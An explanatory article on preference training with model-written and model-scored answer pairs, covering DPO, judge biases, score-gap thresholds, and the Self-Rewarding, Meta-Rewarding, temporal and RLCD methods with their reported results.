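# Preference pairs that language models write and score themselves, and the score-gap thresholds that filter them

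## Preference pairs, judge scores and how DPO uses them

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text and then, in supervised fine-tuning, to imitate good answers to instructions. It learns little from either stage about which of two passable answers people would prefer. Preference training teaches this using preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen answer (marked better) and a rejected answer (marked worse).

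"Chosen" means only that an answer is better than the other one in its pair. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, that both answers may be right, or both wrong, and that a model can still learn from the pair if the label is sound. Developers collect comparisons because people and models can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one.

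For the first years, people judged the models' answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare answers, developers train a reward model on the comparisons, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce answers that earn higher rewards.

### Why models took over the labelling

Human preference data is expensive and slow to buy. Lambert describes a relatively small contract as costing about half a million US dollars for six weeks of weekly deliveries, with the early batches the most likely to be discarded. The answers should come from a recent version of the model in training, so the data becomes outdated if the team isn't ready to use it when it arrives. Many newcomers use model feedback or a ready-made reward model instead.

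Estimates of the cost of labels vary widely, but in all three sources here a model's label costs less than a tenth as much as a person's. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early comparison of model and human feedback, estimated that labeling a pair of forum-post summaries cost 67 cents with a person and 6 cents with a model, which included asking the model twice, once with the summaries in each order. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) estimates 50 cents to a dollar for a person to annotate one example and a tenth of a cent to one cent for a model. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, gives one to ten dollars or more per prompt for human preference data and less than a cent for model feedback. The tasks differ slightly, and the 2023 estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and setting up the model, but correcting for these differences probably wouldn't close the gap.

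Even the cheap labels cost more than training on them. In *Balancing the Budget*, one hour on a GPU that rents for $1.75 an hour was enough to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 examples, or less than 0.02 cents per example.

Model labels had to be reliable as well as cheap. Lambert dates the change to models of GPT-4's class, because Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were too unreliable to supervise data. He also notes that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, so model labels are far from having fully replaced it. A rule of thumb from Lambert's lecture is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels are consistent but heavily biased. Collecting more data averages out noise but doesn't remove a bias that runs through every label.

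### Who writes the answers and who scores them

Pairs with model labels come out of three arrangements.

Under self-scoring, one model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them itself and then trains on the resulting pairs. These pairs are self-labelled in the strict sense, and no outside model corrects the biases that the trained model already has. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025), a survey of models that handle images as well as text, also makes its main distinction between pairs that outside models label and pairs that the target model builds alone. It describes outside labelling as cheap and easy to scale, but notes that it often somewhat reduces data quality.

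In pool-scoring, many models write answers and several models score them, as in COIG-P, a Chinese dataset with fifteen writers and eight scorers. Using several scorers reduces the effect of any single judge's quirks, but most of the answers come from models other than the one being trained.

With a separate judge, the model in training writes the answers and another model, usually a stronger one, scores them. All the answers are then on-policy, meaning that the trained model produced them, and the preferences between them come entirely from the judge.

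Actual datasets do not always fit these boundaries. UltraFeedback, which Lambert counts as the first prominent dataset of this kind, used a pool of models to write answers and a single frontier model to rate them. Tülu 3, a later open training recipe, extended that method and added the trained model's own answers to the pool. The stated reason was that preference training raises and lowers the probabilities of particular texts, which is of limited use if the model would hardly ever write those texts. Delta learning is a rival view that the difference in quality between the two answers matters more than which model wrote them. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 applied this view in 2025 by pairing chosen answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with rejected answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one, using model size in place of a judge's score.

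### Ratings, comparisons and reward models

A judge model is a language model prompted to assess answers, and it doesn't need to be trained for the task. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) describes the two basic ways to prompt one. In single-answer grading, the judge gets one answer and returns a score, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it gets two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. Either prompt can also include a reference solution.

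Four answers need four ratings but six pairwise comparisons, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. However, Zheng and colleagues warn that a judge grading answers one at a time may miss subtle differences, and that absolute scores are likely to change more than comparative verdicts when the judge is replaced. A 7 from one model may not mean the same as a 7 from another. Ratings still have a decisive advantage for filtering, because subtracting one from another gives a score gap, while a plain comparison gives only an order.

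Comparisons have their own weakness, position bias, in which the order of the answers affects the verdict. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, producing answers so similar that even people could not always tell them apart, and then showed each pair to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. These judges date from 2023 and current ones may well do better, but the test resembles judging a pair with a small score gap, where the answers are so close in quality that something irrelevant can decide the verdict. The conservative remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times, which doubles the number of judge calls.

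Judges can also favor padded answers, and may favor their own. The same team took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4. Some judges also gave their own answers a higher win rate than human voters did, by 10% for GPT-4 and 25% for Claude-v1, but the data were too limited to establish a bias. If this bias is real, it should do more harm in a pool where a judge's own answers compete with other models' answers. When a model scores only its own answers, a bonus added equally to all of them doesn't change the score gap.

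A judge's inability to spot errors does not cancel out. On ten maths questions, with each pair shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgements. Asking it to reason step by step cut that to 6, and giving it a reference solution cut it to 3. GPT-4 could solve one elementary problem when asked separately, but the wrong answers misled it when it was judging them.

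A reward model also scores answers, but it is trained specifically to do so. Developers take a language model, often the fine-tuned one, add a layer on top that outputs a single number, and train it on preference pairs until chosen answers tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. The score comes without an explanation and reflects the preferences of whoever labelled the pairs, human or machine.

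### The Bradley-Terry model

To train on pairs, developers need a formula that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward, a number that measures how well $y$ answers $x$. The left-hand side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 2 gives 0.88.

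Training a reward model means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one (w for winning, l for losing). Only differences in reward matter, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the preference probabilities unchanged.

This lets us convert a reward model's score gap into a probability. If the model fits its data, labellers should pick the higher-scored answer about 88% of the time when the gap is 2. A two-point gap on a judge's ten-point scale doesn't correspond to a known probability until someone checks the judge's scores against other labels, so a threshold of 2 chosen for a reward model can't simply be reused for a judge.

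### From a pair to a gradient

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) lists four models that classic RLHF must hold in memory at once: the model being trained, a frozen reference copy, a reward model and a value model that estimates future reward. Classic RLHF also needs fresh answers at every step. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which needs no reward model, value model or fresh answers.

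The derivation starts from the goal of RLHF, which is to maximise the average reward minus $\beta$ times a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. (The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ.) This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

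The best possible model $\pi^*$ takes the reference model's probability for each answer and scales it up or down according to the reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \big( Z(x)\, \pi^*(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \big)$$

and now the Bradley-Terry model comes to the rescue. It uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels out. What remains is the DPO loss:

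$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \log \sigma \big( \beta\, [\, h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l) \,] \big) \Big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the frozen reference, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The log-ratio $h_\theta(y) = \log \big( \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \big)$ is positive when the model in training gives the answer a higher probability than the reference does, and negative when the probability is lower. $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference, and Rafailov and colleagues use 0.1 by default.

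The expression inside $\sigma$ is the implicit reward gap, $m$ for short. It measures how much further the trained model has shifted towards the chosen answer than towards the rejected one, compared with the reference. The gradient, which gives the direction and size of each training step, is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \sigma(-m)\, \big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big) \Big]$$

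where $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the change with respect to the parameters. A step against this gradient raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the gradient weight, which sets how hard each pair pushes.

| Log-ratio difference | Implicit reward gap $m$ at $\beta = 0.1$ | Gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −2 | 0.88 |
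| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.018 |

Every pair starts with a log-ratio difference of zero, because the trained model and the reference are identical at first. A difference of 5 means that the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one have grown about 148-fold. Log-probabilities add up over the tokens (word pieces) of an answer, so over 400 tokens this difference averages only about a hundredth per token. The pair's weight in training is still 0.38. At a difference of 40 the weight is 0.018, and the pair has almost no effect. If the trained model has instead shifted towards the rejected answer, the weight rises towards 1.

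Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weight can ruin the model's output. In their samples, summaries of forum posts repeated the word "when" over and over. Even with the weight, the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, and Lambert notes that training often lowers the probability of both, the rejected one by more.

The DPO loss does not include the judge's score. Each example in $\mathcal{D}$ contains only a prompt, a winner and a loser, so a pair that a judge scored 9 against 3 enters the loss in the same form as a pair it scored 7 against 6. The gradient weight varies from pair to pair, but it comes from the model's own probabilities. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists DPO's failure to account for how distinguishable two answers are as a key limitation of the method. Human data has lost this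 information too. Annotators for Anthropic's early RLHF work marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, which the developers then reduced to a binary label.

DPO gives the most weight to pairs whose labels conflict with the rest of the data, which is a problem when those labels are wrong, as labels on close pairs often are. Every pair, mislabelled or not, starts with a weight of 0.5. If the rest of the data then moves the model towards the answer that is actually better, the implicit reward gap on the mislabelled pair turns negative and its weight rises.

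### Filtering four answers by score gap

Developers who want the judge's score gap to count can change the loss, as several variants of DPO do, or decide beforehand which pairs get into $\mathcal{D}$. The simplest tool for the latter is a score-gap threshold, the smallest gap that a pair may have and still go into training. Suppose a judge gives four answers to one prompt the scores 9, 7, 6 and 3. They form six pairs:

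| Chosen | Rejected | Score gap | Gap at least 2 | Gap more than 2 | Max-min selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 6 | kept | kept | kept |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | kept | kept | dropped |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | kept | kept | dropped |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | kept | kept | dropped |
| 9 | 7 | 2 | kept | dropped | dropped |
| 7 | 6 | 1 | dropped | dropped | dropped |

A threshold of "at least 2" keeps five of the six pairs, while "more than 2" keeps four. The wording matters because judges tend to give whole numbers, so gaps pile up on a few values and "more than 2" effectively means "at least 3". Filtering also changes how often an answer wins or loses. Among all six pairs, the answer with 7 points wins twice and loses once, but under "more than 2" it only wins.

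Max-min selection pairs the highest-scored answer with the lowest-scored one and keeps only that pair for each prompt. It sets no minimum gap, so scores of 8, 8, 7 and 7 still produce a pair with a gap of 1, whereas a threshold of "at least 2" would drop the prompt. Lambert describes UltraFeedback and its derivatives as pairing the top answer with a random lower one. With scores of 9, 7, 6 and 3, that would pair the 9 with the 7, 6 or 3. Another option is to keep every pair. In a test on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions for each of 25,000 openings, ranked them with a sentiment classifier, and used all six pairs from each opening, 150,000 in total.

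None of these rules can filter out a pair that the judge misranks by a wide margin. If the judge overrates long answers, it may score a long, mediocre answer four points above a short, good one, and the pair will pass every threshold in the table.

Researchers test whether a filter helped by training one model with it and one without, then comparing the two on a benchmark. AlignBench uses Chinese-language questions, and a judge model rates each answer from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2 uses English instructions, and a judge model compares each answer with a baseline model's. Its main metric is the length-controlled win rate, the share of comparisons won after a correction for answer length. Because models do the scoring on both benchmarks, a filter can raise scores by bringing the trained model's answers closer to what judge models rate highly, even if the answers are no better.

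## One model that writes, scores and trains on its own answers: Self-Rewarding Language Models

Self-scoring took shape as a research programme in January 2024 with *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, by Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model is trained on human data and then stays fixed while the language model improves, so that data limits what training can achieve. Yuan and colleagues used one model, Llama 2 70B, to both write and score answers, hoping that training would improve it at both tasks.

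### Seed data and the training loop

The loop starts from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked the answers. Yuan and colleagues used 3,200 of its top-ranked English answers to teach the base model to follow instructions, and built another 1,630 examples to teach it to judge answers. Open Assistant has no written ratings, so a model fine-tuned on the 3,200 answers wrote them. The researchers kept the ratings whose order matched the human ranking, and removed some of the examples with a score of 4 because there were so many. Fine-tuning on both sets produced a model called M1.

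Each round of self-training then has five steps:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts in the style of eight examples.
2. The model in training samples four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model rates every answer three times, and the average is the answer's score.
4. The highest-scored and lowest-scored answers form a preference pair, unless their scores are equal, in which case the researchers drop the pair.
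5. DPO trains the model on the pairs.

M1 produced 3,964 pairs and was trained on them to become M2, which then produced 6,942 pairs for training M3. Every label came from the model's own ratings, but Llama 2-Chat supplied the prompts, and Claude 2 compared successive checkpoints on 253 validation prompts to help decide when to stop training.

Dropping pairs with equal scores is the weakest possible score-gap threshold, since any gap above 0 passes. If the ratings are whole numbers, averages of three ratings can differ by as little as a third, so an answer rated 4, 4, 4 and one rated 4, 4, 3 can form a pair. A single rating, which might have come out differently on another try, then decides which answer counts as better.

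Even this threshold can remove most of the data when the judge is poor. When Yuan and colleagues repeated the experiment without the 1,630 judging examples, the model often failed to give a score in the required format, and the scores it did give were typically 4. The same number of prompts yielded only 541 usable pairs in the first round and 429 in the second.

### The five-point prompt

The rating prompt is additive, with one point for each criterion that an answer meets:

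- **First point:** the answer is relevant and gives some information, even if it is incomplete or partly off-topic.
- **Second point:** it covers a substantial part of the question without fully resolving it.
- **Third point:** it deals usefully with the basic elements of the question, even if it reads like a blog post or a search result.
- **Fourth point:** it is recognisably an AI assistant's answer, direct, comprehensive and well organised, with at most slight room for improvement.
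- **Fifth point:** it fits the question perfectly, contains nothing superfluous and shows expert knowledge.

The judge first writes a justification of up to 100 words and then the total score. The prompt also mentions using web search, which the model could not do. None of the criteria explicitly concerns whether the answer is true, and the fourth rewards comprehensiveness, which may have encouraged longer answers.

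The wording of the prompt made a large difference. An earlier prompt also used a five-point scale, but it described five levels of quality and had the model choose one. The same model put 65.1% of answer pairs in the same order as people did when it used the additive prompt, compared with 26.6% when it used the earlier one. Yuan and colleagues think adding up points helps because it breaks the judgement into smaller parts.

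### The Llama 2 results

The three "iterations" in the paper include M1, which had only supervised fine-tuning, so there were just two rounds of training on self-labelled pairs.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Average answer length (characters) | Answer pairs ordered as people ordered them | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 9.94% | 1,092 | 78.7% | 0.279 |
| M2 | 15.38% | 1,552 | 80.4% | 0.331 |
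| M3 | 20.44% | 2,552 | 81.7% | 0.349 |

The win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge and no correction for length. In direct comparisons on 256 other prompts, M2 beat M1 on 55.5% and lost on 11.7%, and M3 beat M2 on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer, and found the same trend. But M3's answers were 2.3 times as long as M1's, and length probably explains some of its advantage.

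The model also became a better judge, though mostly before self-training began. The fine-tuned model's judgments matched people's on 65.1% of pairs without the judging examples and 78.7% with them. Two rounds of self-training added only another 3 points.

Rejected answers were essential to the improvement. Yuan and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on 11,254 answers that the model had rated 5 out of 5, with no rejected answers. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%, so the extra data did not help.

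These results are now dated. Six months later, in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is about a ninth of M3's size but had a higher raw win rate, 22.57%, before any self-rewarding. Later experiments used Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5, which are also 2024 models, and it is unclear how well their results carry over to the models of 2026.

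### When the judge stops improving and the answers keep growing

The preference pairs in the original loop contain answers, not judgements, so the model can become a better judge only as a side effect of following instructions better. This side effect is hard to detect in smaller models. When Wu and colleagues ran four rounds of self-rewarding on Llama 3 8B, the judge's agreement with human rankings started at 63.2% and was 63.0%, 64.1%, 60.2% and 61.5% after successive rounds.

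In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested judges on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known labels. The judge in self-rewarding training was right about 50% of the time with Mistral 7B, no better than chance, and about 60% of the time with its instruction-tuned version. Self-scoring seems to need a model that can already judge reasonably well.

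Meanwhile, answers get longer. Zhou and colleagues ran three rounds on Mistral-7B-Instruct:

| Rounds of DPO | Average answer length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,549 | 16.14% | 23.52% |
| 1 | 1,916 | 26.09% | 26.74% |
| 2 | 2,446 | 27.20% | 24.82% |
| 3 | 2,871 | 28.44% | 24.01% |

The raw win rate in the third column rises every round, but almost all of the improvement disappears after correcting for length. The original Llama 2 experiment reported only raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2, so longer answers could also explain part of the improvement there.

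### Meta-Rewarding: training the judge on its own judgements

Wu and colleagues added preference pairs made of judgements. One model writes answers and rates them with the five-point prompt. It then acts as a "meta-judge", comparing two of its ratings of the same answer and picking the more accurate one.

Each round uses 5,000 prompts. The model writes seven answers to each prompt and rates every answer eleven times, so a single odd rating shifts the average far less than it would with three ratings. To train the judge, the researchers pick the answer whose eleven scores vary most. The meta-judge compares the ratings of that answer two at a time, in both orders. The researchers convert its verdicts into Elo scores, as used in chess, and pair the best rating with the worst. DPO trains the model on pairs of answers and pairs of ratings in the first two rounds, and on pairs of answers alone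 in the last two.

To limit answer length, Wu and colleagues accept a smaller score gap. They choose the shortest answer scoring at least $(1-\rho)S_{\max} + \rho S_{\min}$ and reject the longest answer scoring at most $(1-\rho)S_{\min} + \rho S_{\max}$, where $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest scores. If the scores run from 3 to 5 and $\rho$ is 0.4, its value in the last round, the chosen answer must score at least 4.2 and the rejected answer at most 3.8. The gap can then be as small as 0.4, compared with 2 if the highest- and lowest-scoring answers were paired.

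Over four rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, while the average response length stayed near 2,000 characters. Self-rewarding with length control but no meta-judge reached 35.5%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the meta-judge. After three rounds the two methods were almost level, at 35.5% with the meta-judge and 34.9% without it. Nearly all of the advantage of using the meta-judge appeared in the fourth round, which did not train the judge and used different values of $\rho$ for the two methods.

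The evidence that the judge itself improved is weak. Its agreement with human rankings peaked at 66.6% after two rounds, then fell to 63.0%, about where it had started. On 170 pairs labelled by GPT-4, agreement was 57.4% after four rounds, compared with 56.0% for the original Llama model. With so few pairs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Training the judge also pushed its scores towards the maximum. After one round, the meta-judge preferred the rating with the higher score 97.7% of the time, up from 63.0%, so it was mostly training the judge to give higher scores. The judge's mean score rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5. The judge also began to give scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the prompt allows only whole points, and this restored some of its ability to tell answers apart.

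This bunching causes problems for a fixed score-gap threshold. If all the answers to a prompt score between 4.5 and 5, no gap can exceed 0.5. A threshold of 1 that kept plenty of pairs in the first round would then drop the prompt, even if the answers differed as much in quality as before.

### Training only on pairs where two internal scores agree

A model trained with DPO can also rank answers by the implicit reward gap, which needs no judge prompt. Zhou and colleagues found that during self-rewarding on Mistral 7B, this ranking disagreed with the written ratings on 48% to 52% of pairs in every round. That is about the rate expected by chance, and it is what we should expect if the judge is right only half the time.

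To fix this, they leave the pairs unlabelled until training begins. For each of 4,000 prompts per round, they pick two of the model's answers at random. At every training step, the current model estimates the probability that the first answer is better in two ways. One estimate is $\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the implicit reward gap. The other comes from prompting the model to compare the two answers, averaged over two wordings of the prompt and both orders of the answers.

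An extra loss term pulls the two probabilities together when at least one of the scorers is confident (above 0.7). It also pushes them away from 0.5, since two scorers that always gave 0.5 would agree perfectly but couldn't rank the answers. DPO then uses only the pairs that both scorers rank in the same order. Unlike a score-gap threshold, this filter doesn't depend on how far apart the two answers' scores are.

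After three rounds on Mistral 7B, the new method had raised the length-controlled win rate from 10.8% to 24.9%. Plain self-rewarding ended at 10.7%, and training the same base model on pairs labelled by Skywork-Reward, a strong outside reward model, raised the rate to 15.9%. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the new method reached 35.0%, compared with 24.0% for plain self-rewarding.

Zhou and colleagues also repeated the last round on Mistral 7B with parts of the method removed. The win rate was 24.9% with the full method, 22.4% without the agreement filter, and 22.7% without the consistency loss. Each part helped, but even with one removed, the last round improved on the previous round's 18.5%. Answers doubled in length over the three rounds, even though the scores penalized length.

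On RewardBench, the pairs on which the two scorers agreed had more accurate labels than either scorer gave alone, so the filter seems to remove some errors. The scorers can still agree on a wrong label, because both scores come from the same model and can share its mistakes.

### Judging single steps in maths

Yuan and colleagues saw little improvement on mathematics and logical reasoning. A score out of five for a long solution can fail to reflect a single wrong step.

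Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, using GPT-4o as the judge. Its agreement with people was 0.32 when it scored whole solutions and 0.88 when it compared two candidates for a single step. The paper's method therefore compares candidate steps instead of rating whole answers.

At each point in a solution, the model writes six candidates for the next step and compares them with one another. The candidate with the most wins becomes the chosen step, and the one with the fewest becomes the rejected step. The solution continues from the chosen step. If all the candidates have the same number of wins, the procedure discards the previous step and its pair, then goes back to try again. The threshold is again a gap of more than 0, here measured in wins.

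The experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 7 and 72 billion parameters through three rounds of DPO on step pairs. Average accuracy over six maths benchmarks rose from 51.3% to 55.7% for the smaller model and from 55.9% to 60.6% for the larger one. With whole-answer self-rewarding, the smaller model's average rose from 51.9% to 53.1%, while the larger model's fell from 57.1% to 55.8%.

The result is less solid than these averages suggest. About four-fifths of the larger model's gain comes from solving three more problems on AIME 2024 and five more on AMC 2023, both small competition sets. It gained only about one point each on GSM8K and MATH, which have many more problems. The smaller model's 3.8-point gain on MATH is better evidence that the method helps.

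Self-training barely changed the judge's accuracy here too. On 500 held-out step pairs, the larger model was right 95.6% of the time both before and after self-training, and the smaller one went from 92.8% to 92.2%. Accuracy was high from the start because Zhang and colleagues built the judging examples with OpenAI's o1 and a reward model trained on PRM800k, a public set of labelled reasoning steps. The model then labelled its own pairs, but much of its judging skill came from this stronger supervision.

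### The shrinking score gap

As a model improves, its worst answers improve along with its best ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, 2025) tracked this over four rounds of plain self-rewarding on Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o-mini scored the pairs from every round, so changes in the trained model's own scoring standards could not affect the measurement. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank by a factor of nine, and the model's internal representations of the two also became more similar.

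Wang and colleagues argue that this starves DPO of its training signal. The DPO gradient contains the difference between the gradients for the two answers, and they prove a bound on its size:

$$\big\| \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big\| \le C \, \| h_w - h_l \|$$

Here $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the pair. As the representations converge, the right-hand side goes to zero. The gradient weight never exceeds 1, so the whole gradient also goes to zero.

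In their own experiment, however, plain self-rewarding slowed down without collapsing. Its length-controlled win rate after each round was 13.3%, 17.0%, 17.5% and 19.9%. A simpler explanation for the slowdown is that labels become less reliable when two answers are nearly equal in quality. Under both explanations, wider gaps should help.

The remedy widens the gap from both ends:

1. The current model and the original fine-tuned model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all fourteen.
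2. The chosen answer is the current model's best. The rejected answer is the lowest-scored of all fourteen, whichever model wrote it.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers.
4. If the best of these scores higher than the chosen answer, it takes that answer's place.
5. The current model, not the temporary one, then trains on the improved pairs.

Each round of this method needs two DPO runs, so Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of it with four rounds of plain self-rewarding. Its length-controlled win rate was 27.9%, against 19.9% for plain self-rewarding. Most of the gain came from using old answers as the rejected ones, since a version without the future model reached 25.7%.

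The benefit varied a lot between models. The win rate was 34.0% instead of 21.5% for Qwen2.5 7B, but only 38.7% instead of 35.6% for Llama 3.1 70B, and there was practically no difference for a 3-billion-parameter Llama.

Old answers are no longer on-policy, so the method resembles delta learning, where a weaker model supplies the rejected answers. If most rejected answers come from the original model, the trained model can lower its loss just by moving away from that model's style, whether or not the new style is better.

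Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the self-judge with Auto-J, a separate judge model. With both ways of building pairs, the 6-billion-parameter version did about as well as self-judging, and the 13-billion-parameter version did better. But an outside judge does not always improve results. When Wu and colleagues used Starling-RM-34B, a much larger reward model, to select the pairs for their first round, the win rate was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% for Meta-Rewarding. They suspect that Starling's bias toward long answers caused the lower win rate.

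### What the 2026 guarantees prove

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, give what they describe as the first rigorous guarantees for the self-rewarding loop. However, their reward is $\log \pi_t(y \mid x)$, the log-probability that the current model gives to its own answer, rather than a written rating, and it uses no judge prompt or criteria.

Putting this reward into the exact solution behind DPO, with the current model as the reference, gives an ideal next model proportional to $\pi_t(y \mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$. Suppose that $\beta$ is 1 and three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One round squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which raises the most likely answer to 0.66, and a second round raises it to 0.87. The order of the answers never changes, so if the most likely answer is wrong, each round makes the model more likely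 to give it.

The theorems therefore concern confidence. Let $y_t^*$ be the most likely answer to prompt $x$ after $t$ rounds. Fu and colleagues define a condition number $\kappa_t$ as the average over prompts of $1/\pi_t(y_t^* \mid x)$, so a high value means the model spreads its probability over many answers. It becomes enormous for long answers because the token probabilities multiply. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the whole answer has a probability of about 1 in 38,000.

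In the first theorem, a single round of training fails on a prompt if the model's most likely answer still has a probability of at most one half. For some hard problems, any algorithm that trains on $n$ samples must fail at a rate of at least roughly $\sqrt{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi| / n}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could choose from. An unsure model therefore needs a lot of data to reliably become confident in one round.

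The second theorem covers $T$ rounds:

$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^* \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \lesssim \frac{1}{\gamma\delta} \Big( \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{cn}} + q^{(T-1)/2} \sqrt{\tfrac{\kappa_0}{n}} \Big)$$

The left-hand side is the share of prompts on which the final model gives its most likely answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. $\gamma$ is the smallest lead, in log-probability, that the most likely answer ever has over the runner-up, and $c$ is the lowest probability of a most likely answer on any prompt in any round. The factor $q = 1/(1+\sqrt{cn})$ is always below 1, and $\lesssim$ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem also assumes that the ideal model is among those that training can reach.

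The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, but it is never larger than the remaining term. This is because Fu and colleagues define $c$ to cover the starting model as well, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$. Iterating beyond the first round can therefore improve the bound by at most a factor of two, and a poor starting model still weakens the bound through $c$. This undercuts their conclusion that iteration overcomes a poor starting model.

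Even a much tighter bound would not show whether people prefer the answers. The result also does not carry over directly to the five-point prompt, because a model can give a high rating to an answer it was unlikely to write. Success in this sense would also leave little to train on. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.9, at least 81% of its pairs of samples will be identical, and identical answers have no score gap.

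## Prompting for a better and a worse answer: RLCD and DLMA

According to the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a model's good answers must be identified before it can train on its own output. In self-rewarding, the model writes answers and is then prompted to judge them. The alternative is to prompt the model for a good answer and a bad one, then label each by what the prompt asked for, which requires no judge.

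In *RLCD* (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation), Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) built preference pairs by prompting a model for a better and a worse answer. They argue that two answers to the same prompt are often about equally good, so a model's choice between them is mostly noise. In one of their examples, a user wants to spread a damaging claim about someone. Both sampled answers went along with it, yet LLaMA-7B gave one of them a 0.577 probability of being better. About 60% of the model's labels showed an even weaker preference.

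### One question, two prompts

In RLCD, the model continues a written conversation between a person and an assistant from two prompts. The positive prompt opens the assistant's turn with the label "Assistant (giving a helpful response)", and the negative prompt opens it with "Assistant (giving an unhelpful response)". The answer to the positive prompt becomes the chosen answer, and the answer to the negative prompt becomes the rejected one.

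The rest of the conversation is the same in both prompts, except that any earlier assistant turns carry the opposite description, which sharpens the contrast. Yang and colleagues keep the wording this similar because any differences in format or tone between the prompts would carry over to the answers, and the model would learn them along with the intended difference.

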